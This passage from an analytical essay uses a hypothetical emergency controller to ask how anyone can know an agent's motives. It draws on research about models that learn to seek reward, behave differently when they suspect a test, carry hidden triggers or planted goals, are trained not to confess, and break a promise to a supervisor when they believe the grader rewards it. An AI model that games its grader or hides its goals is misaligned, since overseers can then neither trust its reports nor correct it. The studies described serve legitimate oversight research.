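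Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose that C's designers have enough computing for 1,000 training runs. If all of them simulate the same kind of leak, the narrow rule "close valve 3 when the pressure passes 200" can earn a reward every time. If the designers instead use 100 kinds of emergency, with ten runs of each, that rule earns rewards in only ten runs, while a strategy such as "work out what the scorer wants and do that" can earn them in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety allowed reward-seeking to win even if it was very rare at the start.

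This is a problem for the owners, because varied tests are the natural remedy for a narrow record. Variety extends the range of conditions in which they have seen C behave well, and makes C less likely to depend on some accident of the simulator. It could also favour the goal of protecting the town, since that strategy works across many emergencies. But whenever the scorer makes a mistake, a system that aims at the score gets a higher score than one that aims at protecting the town. Varied training can therefore improve the record while producing a goal that the record can't reveal. Højmark and colleagues found some evidence of such a drift in an OpenAI model. Later versions in a training run sided more with their grader when they believed it favoured something different from what the model's users or developers wanted.

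Other experiments show that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, while their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved. Qureshi reports an experiment by Owain Evans's research group in which a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes behaved well until someone mentioned the sea, a trigger that testers would be unlikely to think of.

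*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic trained on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but like the normal model, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. This is nearly the reverse of how an ordinary opportunist acts, behaving well when watched and badly in private. Watching the model more closely would therefore have been the wrong precaution, which is one reason to find out what goal a system has, not merely that its goal might be bad.

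Rewarding good conduct can still be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. The improvements persisted when people tried to provoke the models into behaving badly. Rewarding bad conduct, meanwhile, doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that models rewarded for cheating on coding tasks cheated only to a limited extent elsewhere and showed almost no other misconduct.

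These results are good reason to think that some kinds of training make a bad goal less likely, although the tests still measure conduct. If such training reduced the share of systems with an opportunist's goal from one in ten to one in 100, the owners would start with odds of 99 to one in C's favour. Those better odds would come from how C was trained, and another 1,000 faultless runs of the ordinary kind would not improve them.

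## Finding out an agent's motives

Better training may improve the odds that Controller C has a good goal, but the plant's owners still want to know which goal it has. They also want to know, before the night when it matters, whether Operator B really cares about the town.

### Signs and impostors

The qualities that make people trustworthy are hidden, so *Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) and a companion essay, *Trust in Signs*, treat trust as a matter of working out what type of person one is dealing with. People can judge this only from what they observe, such as an accent, a uniform or a letter of reference. An opportunist who knows which signs people look for can imitate them, so people also have to decide whether to trust the signs.

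A sign is good when it is easy for trustworthy people to display and hard for impostors. It separates the two perfectly if the burden on a trustworthy person is less than she gains by being trusted, and the burden on an opportunist is more than he could gain. Suppose the operator's job is worth 50 units to a sincere candidate and 100 to an opportunist, who hopes to profit from betraying the owners. A sign that burdens her by 10 units and him by 120 will keep him out. If it burdens him by only 80, he will display it too. That sign would have worked in a job where betrayal was worth less, so the most tempting jobs need the signs that are hardest to fake.

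Imperfect signs of motive can still help. Suppose 10% of candidates are opportunists, and every sincere candidate can display a particular sign but only one opportunist in five can. Then only about 2% of the people who display it are opportunists.

Gambetta later studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York with Heather Hamill. The drivers had to decide within seconds whether a stranger at the kerb might rob them, and they tended to prefer older passengers to younger ones and women to men. An elderly passenger looks old without trying, but a young robber would find it hard to pass for seventy. A friendly greeting is much less useful because anyone can give one, and a language model's apology is a poor sign of its motives for the same reason.

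The owners could ask operators to log their own mistakes, including those nobody else would have noticed. Honest logging would cause B some embarrassment, but an operator who had been skipping safety checks for months would lose his job. He could imitate B by confessing to a few harmless slips, so the log would be better evidence of an operator's motives if the owners sometimes learned of a serious mistake independently and waited to see whether the operator logged it.

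### One lie and one good landing

A single act can also be evidence of an agent's motives, though some acts reveal more than others. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people reason differently about morality and ability. We expect honest people to behave honestly nearly all the time, but we know that dishonest people can behave honestly when it suits them, so a dishonest act reveals more than an honest one. With skill, a good performance reveals more than a bad one, because an expert pianist may play badly when she is tired, but a beginner can't play a difficult sonata well even once.

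Some invented figures show why this can be good reasoning. Suppose that honest people falsify a log 2% of the time when they have something to gain by it, and dishonest people 30% of the time. A dishonest person is then 15 times as likely as an honest one to make a false entry. An honest person is only 1.4 times as likely as a dishonest one to make a true entry, so it takes about eight true entries to offset a false one. Suppose also that a skilled pilot lands well in a dangerous crosswind 80% of the time, and an unskilled pilot 5% of the time. The skilled pilot is 16 times as likely to land well, while the unskilled pilot is less than five times as likely to land badly.

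As with the informer's reports to the general, the true entries count only if the operator had something to gain by lying.

The difference between honesty and skill may also be smaller for ordinary people than for very honest or very dishonest people. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that people expect someone who is moderately fair to be unfair at times. If most people are dishonest now and then, a single lie is weaker evidence of a dishonest character.

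### How steady is character?

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another, and the correlation between any two tests was only about 0.2. The philosopher John Doris used findings like this in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that most people don't have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, but much narrower ones, such as being honest in exams or kind when they aren't busy. This view is called situationism.

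Doris also relied on experiments in which something trivial seemed to change how people behaved. In one, Darley and Batson's study of seminary students, 10% of those who were late helped the man in the doorway, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry. In another, by Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972), 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a woman pick up some papers, but only one of the 25 who hadn't found a dime did.

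Two later studies tried to repeat the second result and found no such effect. Batson and colleagues followed up the first result in 1978, again with only 40 students, and found that being in a hurry reduced helping mainly when the students thought the researcher badly needed them to arrive. Some of the students who hurried past may therefore have been torn between two people who needed them, rather than uncaring.

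The evidence on obedience is stronger. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 men obeyed a researcher's orders to keep giving what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When the researcher gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did so. Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% were prepared to go further, compared with about 80% in Milgram's version. An operator who cares about the town may still keep the plant running if a supervisor is there insisting on it.

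One reply to Doris is that a single act is a poor measure of character, just as a single question is a poor measure of someone's knowledge of history. If single acts correlate at 0.2, a standard formula in psychology gives the correlation between the averages of two sets of k acts:

0.2k ÷ (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

With 25 acts in each set, the correlation is 0.86. So people do differ reliably in how honest they are on average.

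But the owners care about one night. On the same assumptions, the average of 25 past acts correlates with a single new act at about 0.42, and averaging more acts would not raise the correlation above 0.45.

Another reply is that virtue has always been rare, and that the 10% who stopped even though they were late may have had it. This preserves the idea of a compassionate character, but it doesn't help the owners unless they can tell who has one.

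Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda give a more useful reply, based on a study they and their colleagues made of children at a summer camp. They found that individual children behaved in stable patterns that depended on the situation. One child regularly became aggressive when other children teased him but not when an adult told him off, and another did the opposite. If adults are similar, the owners should ask how B behaves when tired, hurried or under orders, and not only whether B is caring. Doris could agree, since he accepts that narrow traits exist.

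### Interviewers, formulas and lie detectors

Research on lie detection suggests that even an experienced manager would struggle to judge a candidate's motives by talking to them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and those with professional experience did no better.

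Experts also tend to do worse than simple formulas when they predict behaviour. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared an expert's judgement with a statistical rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts clearly won in 6–16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. People probably give too much weight to the vivid details an interview provides.

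The psychologist Paul Meehl, who championed formulas, described the best exception to relying on them. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Rare facts like this can matter more than anything in the formula. A formula also needs many past cases with known outcomes. The owners could probably build one to predict who will turn up late, but not who will betray a town, because hardly anyone has betrayed one.

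### Screening nuclear workers

The nuclear industry has the same difficulty and relies on repeated screening. In the United States, the armed forces, the Department of Energy and civilian power plants all run programmes for people with access to weapons, dangerous materials or reactors. The department's programme starts with a background investigation, a medical examination, a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. Doctors, supervisors and security officials review each employee again every year, and employees take random drug and alcohol tests in between. Colleagues must report worrying changes in behaviour, and managers can take someone off sensitive work while they investigate.

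Repeating the checks makes sense because people change, but much less is known about how accurate the checks are. In the 1970s and 1980s the American military removed thousands of people a year from nuclear duties, a few per cent of those enrolled in the programme, often for drug use or poor discipline. Those figures don't show how many of the people removed would have done harm, or how many dangerous people stayed.

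In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council estimated how well lie-detector tests could identify spies at the government's nuclear laboratories. It assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence suggested was likely. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners set it to accuse fewer innocent employees, most of the spies would pass.

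When a motive is very rare, nearly everyone that a test for it picks out is innocent. Such a test can still be useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, as long as the people who use it remember this.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, says that the co-pilot's instructors and examiners had rated his professional level as above standard. He had passed his last proficiency check five months before the crash. None of the pilots who flew with him in the months before it had reported any concerns.

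The skill checks correctly showed that he could fly, but they didn't test for what went wrong. He had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and the doctors who examined him each year knew this. They assessed his mental state by talking to him and observing him, and noticed nothing wrong. Symptoms returned in December 2014, after his last examination. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors also signed him off work, including for the day of the crash, but he didn't give his employer all the certificates.

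There was even a sign in his conduct on the outward flight that morning. While alone in the cockpit, he briefly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, which the BEA thought might have been a rehearsal. He did this during a descent that controllers had ordered, and French controllers' screens didn't then display the altitude a pilot had selected.

He was seriously ill, and it would be wrong to conclude that people with depression are generally dangerous. But like the opportunist, he had good reason to hide what the airline most needed to know. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had permanently lost his fitness to fly, he would have lost a career he had worked towards for years. His insurance would have paid him a single sum of about €59,000 but wouldn't have replaced his income. His illness may also have impaired his judgement about whether to report it.

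The investigators didn't recommend a full psychiatric examination for every pilot. Most of the specialists they consulted thought it would achieve little, because sudden psychosis is rare and hard to predict, and patients can hide their symptoms. Their eleven recommendations concentrated on making information easier to obtain:

- closer follow-up of pilots who have had psychiatric problems;
- clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public;
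- support groups run by other pilots;
- conditions under which pilots may fly while taking antidepressants;
- help with the financial consequences of losing a licence; and
- regular analysis of cases in which pilots become incapacitated in flight.

Several of these would reduce what a pilot loses by admitting he is ill. In Bacharach and Gambetta's terms, a pilot's assurance that he is well is a poor sign of health, because a sick pilot can give it as easily as a healthy one. An admission of illness is far more informative, but few people will make one if it ruins them. The BEA noted that in the French nuclear industry, an employee who becomes unfit for a job moves to another at the same salary.

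Aviation doctors accept roughly a 1% annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, partly because a second pilot can take over. The crash showed that a second pilot is much less help if the first one locks the cockpit door. The investigators therefore suggested a target at least 100 times stricter for mental disorders that might lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, though they admitted that this might be hard to reach.

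### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Researchers can test methods for finding a machine's motives by giving a machine a known motive and checking whether the methods find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing supposed flaws in the automatic systems that score models during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and was then trained not to admit it.

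Four teams who didn't know the model's goal then had three days to find it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The training data also helped a lot, because it contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, and there might have been no such documents if the goal had arisen by accident.

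Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. With the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings of texts for the model being tested to continue, this rose to 58.0%.

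Tools for looking inside the models did less well. They helped with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned it from examples, and one tool made the investigator considerably worse overall. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators may not use a tool well even when it produces the right evidence. Models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit. This is worrying because a developer could accidentally teach a model to hide its goal by penalising it whenever the goal showed.

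### Changing what a model believes

To find out whether Operator A works only for the bonus, the owners would ideally make two copies of A, convince one that the bonus now rewards something else, and see whether the copies behave differently. Nobody can do this to a person, but Højmark and colleagues did something very similar with versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They found that later versions sided more with their grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work in training.

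Researchers wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which the grader and another authority, such as the company's leaders, had opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. Telling the model directly what the grader wanted would have been easier, but the model might have recognised the instruction as a test. In an earlier attempt, one model chose what users wanted because it thought the graders would reward that choice.

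Most of the tests were about harmless points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The shift towards the grader appeared even in these tests, while behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The most striking test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

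| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Comparing the columns suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it thought would earn a reward. Someone who saw only the last column would instead conclude that training had made the model more honest.

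Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, though it often failed for a model trained to please users. It also detected the expected difference in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one of them, the average shift in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15.

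The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed the copies in other ways, and the models didn't always recall their new beliefs when those beliefs were relevant. If a model showed no difference, it might lack the motive, or the documents might not have worked. A more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs and change its behavior in response.

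### Reading goals from the inside

The experiment on o3 still uses conduct, in two imagined worlds, as evidence of a motive. Other researchers have tried to read goals directly from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

The most precise result so far comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a programming model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Before the model began the next task, they found signs of it in 122 of the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A description based on these heads matched the next task about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and more than 90% of the time three steps before the work began.

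They then copied the same signals into a run in which the model was writing in a different programming language. The model usually carried out the copied task in the new language. This is good evidence that the signals influence what the model does, because copying a mere by-product wouldn't have had that effect.

Whether these signals amount to a goal depends partly on how a goal is defined. The model seems to work out its current task repeatedly by rereading its instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that some theories of intention require a single state that lasts until the job is done, and others don't. The method was much less accurate outside programming. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word, the descriptions were right only 36% of the time on average.

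The owners would need to read the goal behind C's actions. Knowing that C is about to close valve 3 could give them a few moments' warning, but it wouldn't show them that goal, because C would close the valve whether it was trying to stop the gas or to get the right entry in the log.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) came closer to reading this deeper kind of motive. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, scoring each description by how close the reconstruction was to the original. To test the method, they gave it to AI investigators examining a model with the same planted goal that Marks's teams had looked for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigators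 found the goal 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is progress, but they still missed the goal in at least 85% of attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such false claims don't become rarer as training continues. An invented motive is harder to catch than an invented jacket, which can be found by checking the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

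The descriptions suggested that on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, a version of Claude suspected it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this against the model's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe, but they found that the signs of suspicion became less common when they made a test more realistic. If C can tell a simulated emergency from a real one, its 1,000 successful runs are weaker evidence about what it will do when there is gas in the pipes.

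### Are machines easier to read than people?

None of these methods gives evidence about motives that is completely independent of conduct. Researchers trust a reading of a model's activations because it matched a goal they had planted, or because changing the activations changed what the model did. But once they have checked a method this way, they can use it where conduct reveals nothing, as doctors use a blood test to find a disease before symptoms appear. How far they can trust the method depends on the cases used to check it, and the goals planted so far have been fairly simple.

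We have no comparable way to look inside people for a hidden motive, and their own accounts are unreliable even when sincere. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Operator B may sincerely believe that concern for the town keeps B alert, when it is mostly fear of the supervisor.

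A model isn't necessarily better at reporting its own motives than a person is. Models can explain their own activations better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from how they are built, since a model already works with its own kind of activations and another model would have to translate them. The advantage of a machine like C is that engineers can copy it, run it through the same emergency a thousand times, change its beliefs, and inspect its training data.

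People are easier to read in other respects. We have a lifetime's experience of what people want and how they behave when they are hiding something. We aren't good at spotting lies, but we know roughly which temptations to worry about. B's neighbours may have watched B look after a sick parent for ten years, which would have been a lot of work for a pretence. C can produce kind words with almost no effort, and its goal may be one that no human has ever had, such as a correct entry in a log.

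The owners can test that suspicion. They could train one copy of C to believe that the scorer checks the log, and another to believe that the scorer checks the gas. They could then give both copies a simulated emergency in which a valve sticks open while the log shows it as closed. If only the second copy tries to stop the gas, C has been working for the score. If both copies try, that is better evidence of a good goal than another 1,000 ordinary successes, provided that each copy believed what it was taught and didn't recognise the test.

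## Whether an artificial system can be trustworthy or only reliable

Suppose both copies of Controller C try to stop the gas, and C passes every other test the owners can think of. Some philosophers would still deny that C is trustworthy. They think a machine, unlike a bookkeeper, is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, just as a number is the wrong kind of thing to have a colour.

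Whether an artificial system can be trustworthy or only reliable became a practical question in 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense".

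### The category argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Trust differs from reliance because someone we trust can betray us, and not only disappoint us.
2. Only an agent that can act out of goodwill, or be responsible for what it does, can betray us.
3. An AI system can't act out of goodwill, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it.
4. An AI system can't be responsible for what it does.
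5. So we can rely on an AI system but not trust it, and something that nobody can trust can't be trustworthy.

Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say that Johnny-Bot betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice.

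The story shows little about machines, since a human chauffeur who refused to run a red light for fear of killing someone wouldn't have betrayed the passenger either. A better test would be a car that took long detours past shops that paid its manufacturer. Passengers who found out would surely feel betrayed by the company rather than the car. This supports Ryan, who accepts that we can trust the people and companies behind a machine.

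Ryan's claim about goodwill is less secure. It comes from Jones's 1996 definition, but Jones later required only that an agent be responsive to being counted on. Véliz and her critics disagree about whether an agent must feel something to be responsive in this way. Ryan was also writing about systems built for one kind of task. Models now do many kinds of work, so it is less plausible that they only give responses their programmers specified, though this doesn't show that they feel anything.

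Risk-assessment theories of trust, like Gambetta's, do not require the trusted party to have a motive. Ryan agrees that AI systems can meet these theories' conditions, but he argues that the theories describe reliance, not trust. Durán and Pozzi, however, begin with the example that we trust doctors because they went to medical school, learned medicine and can apply it to particular patients. These are all reasons to think a doctor is competent. Ryan could say that patients take a doctor's goodwill for granted, and some certainly do.

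### Obligations that come from a function

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp deny that trustworthiness requires goodwill or responsibility. On their general account, it means being strongly disposed to fulfil one's obligations. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), they explain how a machine could have obligations by appealing to its function. A thing's *design function* is what its designers meant it to do. Its *etiological function* is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts still exist because they pump blood, so a heart that doesn't pump properly isn't working as it should. A knife usually has both functions, since its maker meant it to cut and people kept making knives because they cut.

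A program's design can conflict with the history of its kind. Suppose a company designs a program for diagnosing cancer that can't recognise the most common tumours, or even adds a line that makes it crash whenever it encounters one. The program works as designed. But programs of this kind exist because they find tumours, and Simion and Kelp hold that this history overrides the design, so the program is untrustworthy. Likewise, if C's designers had built it to delay shutdowns and protect production, C would be an untrustworthy emergency controller even if it worked as designed.

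The account also explains why different systems need different qualities. People need to know why a program refused them a mortgage so that they can improve their credit score. An explanation of a complicated diagnosis may mean little to a patient, so a diagnostic program might be trustworthy without giving one.

However, the history of a kind of machine protects people only if that kind has survived by serving them. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that YouTube's recommender system has survived by keeping people watching. If it does this by promoting conspiracy theories, it still fulfils its function perfectly, and so seems maximally trustworthy on this account. Carter considers limiting the account to systems meant to represent the world accurately, such as diagnostic programs. But then a system that writes code could be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

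In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a murder when the boss orders one. They think moral norms can rule out using the recommender without making it any less trustworthy.

This reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less useful as advice. A program that wrote convincing scam emails would count as trustworthy at deceiving its victims. When the townspeople ask whether C is trustworthy, they want to know whether they can safely depend on it. If the reply is right, they would first have to ask what C is for and whose interests it serves, as the generals should have asked about the spy in Jones's example.

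Nyrup would instead derive a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it is part of. Kelp and Simion object that the machines that replaced factory workers would then have moral duties too. That is less absurd than they suggest. People don't think a metal press is wicked, but they do say it ought to stop when someone's hand is in the way, whether or not its designer thought of that.

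Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer creating a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles and who survives because she is good at it. She still has no obligation to navigate, and Choi thinks the same is true of a satnav. Kelp and Simion answer that a function requires a thing to do its job only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs violates no obligation. This doesn't answer the case of the woman, who could be healthy, in an ordinary car, and still free to stop navigating. They could say that she, unlike a satnav, is a person with a life of her own. But then a satnav's "obligation" seems to be only a standard that it can meet or miss, as a heart can, and Ryan could accept that standard while still calling the satnav merely reliable.

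Choi also thinks a willingness to do more than one has to can make an agent more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion disagree. They give the example of two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives each child a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy.

### Trusting the people around the machine

Another objection to Simion and Kelp's account is that it seems to imply that machines can betray us, which they are willing to accept. If betrayal means the failure of something we were entitled to expect, and not just able to predict, as Hawley's partner could predict his dinner, then a machine that fails in its function can betray us. They add that people say they trust their own car and distrust their neighbour's rusty old one. If we can't trust machines, all these people are mistaken.

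Everyday speech is weak evidence here because, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, people use "trust" and "rely" almost interchangeably. Someone may say that she trusts her bathroom scales and relies on her cardiologist. The point about entitlement is better. You are entitled to expect a new kettle to boil water, but if it doesn't, you complain to the shop, which suggests that the entitlement is a claim on the people who sold it.

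Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, develops this idea into a theory. She keeps goodwill as a condition of trustworthiness, but applies it to the network of designers, companies and institutions around a system. The network is trustworthy if these people and organisations are trustworthy and the technology is reliable. Ryan makes a similar point about eBay, whose users rely on its algorithms but trust the company to deal fairly if a seller cheats them.

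Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. Good intentions can also fail in simpler ways. Suppose C's designers assume the instrument supplier has tested everything under a power cut, while the supplier assumes the designers have. Everyone means well and each part meets its specification, yet C fails in half of the emergencies that involve a power cut. Song could say that competent designers would have asked, and that competence is part of being trustworthy. That seems right, but the owners would then need to know whose job it was to ask, and they can't learn that from anyone's good intentions.

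### Is accuracy enough?

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems lack motives and goodwill, but would still allow us to call them trustworthy. They propose two related notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both apply where someone is vulnerable, and both require reliability and something more. In a person, that may be a motive or a moral obligation, while in an AI system it includes fairness, openness about how it works, respect for people's autonomy, and human oversight.

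Their main example is a program for detecting skin cancer. Some programs of this kind have performed much worse on dark skin. Suppose one gives the right result for 98% of 900 light-skinned patients and 68% of 100 dark-skinned patients. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a dark-skinned patient would be unwise to depend on it.

The program in this example isn't reliable for dark-skinned patients, which Buijsman's question about which cases to count already covers, so the example doesn't quite show that reliability is too narrow an idea. Oversight is a better example, because a program could be equally accurate for everyone while the hospital using it gave no doctor the power to overrule it. You couldn't tell this from the program's accuracy figures. Remembering to check such things seems more important than deciding whether to use the word "trustworthy" for them or just list them.

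Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, think that what people need from many AI systems is a clear report of how reliable they are. They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials decide whether to investigate a report that a child is being mistreated. The tool uses hundreds of pieces of data to produce a score out of 20, which is meant to predict whether child welfare services will be involved in the long term. If the score is high enough, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise the decision falls to a human screener, who may have information the tool lacks, for example that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other.

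The screener needs to know when the score is right. Dorsch and Deroy argue that it would help to know how confident the tool was, what it based the score on and what would have changed the score. A score of 18 with 80% confidence deserves more weight than the same score with 20% confidence. They cite experiments in which this kind of information helped people judge when to rely on an AI system. It wouldn't help, they argue, if the tool understood morality, because even a morally perfect person could misjudge which children were in danger. Nor would it help to learn that fear, rather than sadness, had led the tool to a score of 15.

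One measure they recommend, the F1 score, isn't suitable for this purpose. It combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a tool flags 100 families, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 that it should have flagged, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. These figures are the same for every telephone call, so the screener can't use them to tell which call to doubt. The screener needs a separate confidence figure for each case, and about 80% of the judgements marked "80% confident" should turn out to be right.

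A more serious problem is that the tool predicts whether child welfare services will get involved, rather than whether a child will be harmed. If officials investigated poor families more readily than rich ones for the same conduct, the tool could predict their involvement very well and still mislead people about which children were in danger. C would have the same fault if it were reliable at producing the right entry in the log.

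Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems trained on data with known right answers, and they accept that moral trust is useful where there is no record. For example, you may let your partner cut your hair for the first time, though they have no record as a hairdresser, because you know they will be careful for your sake. There is also no record for an emergency that nobody thought to simulate. C's confidence figures would come from the emergencies it was trained on, so they might be wrong when the owners most needed them. For advice on familiar kinds of case, though, Dorsch and Deroy are probably right that a screener needs good information about a tool's reliability more than a tool with a conscience.

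### The artificial nanny

Carroll, in *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, argues that trustworthy AI would actually be worse than reliable AI. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A future machine could have goodwill. It might have friendly feelings, treat our dependence on it as a compelling reason to act, or be capable of ill will but not act on it.
2. Even a strong disposition sometimes fails, as when a kind person wakes up hating everyone.
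3. If a machine's goodwill failed, it would betray us, which is a deeper harm than a malfunction.
4. A machine that is merely reliable can malfunction but can't betray us.
5. We can choose which kind to build, so we should build the merely reliable kind.

Carroll imagines an artificial nanny. If it looked after a child out of affection, it might stop caring and so betray the parents, whereas a nanny that was reliable only in the way a bookshelf is could at worst break down.

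The argument works if the two nannies are equally safe, but they may not be. Suppose the merely reliable nanny would injure a child on three days in 10,000, and the affectionate one on one day in 10,000. Parents who chose the first to avoid betrayal would accept three times as many injuries. To justify that choice, they would have to think an injury through betrayal more than three times as bad as the same injury through a malfunction, and the child would probably disagree. An affectionate nanny might also notice a danger that no programmer had foreseen. But its moods might make it less safe, and we don't know which nanny would be safer because nobody has built an affectionate one.

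Building a machine that fails the way a bookshelf does may also be harder than Carroll suggests. A robot nanny trained with rewards might learn to keep the child quiet instead of safe, even if the robot felt nothing. If it gave the child sleeping pills, calling this a malfunction would do little to comfort the parents.

### Paying to avoid betrayal

Many people seem to accept extra danger to avoid betrayal. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between safety devices. With one air bag, 2% of drivers in serious crashes would die. With another, only 1% would die from the crash, but the force of the air bag itself would kill an additional one in 10,000. Most people preferred the first, even though 200 drivers would die in 10,000 serious crashes with it and only 101 with the second. People made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines. When Koehler and Gershoff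 replaced the risk from the device with an equal risk that involved no betrayal, most people chose the safer option.

This finding is a problem for both Ryan and Carroll. An air bag has no goodwill, yet people were willing to face much more danger to avoid one that might kill the driver it was supposed to protect. Either people can feel betrayed by a device, or this aversion isn't about motives. In either case, people might feel the same aversion to other machines that have no goodwill.

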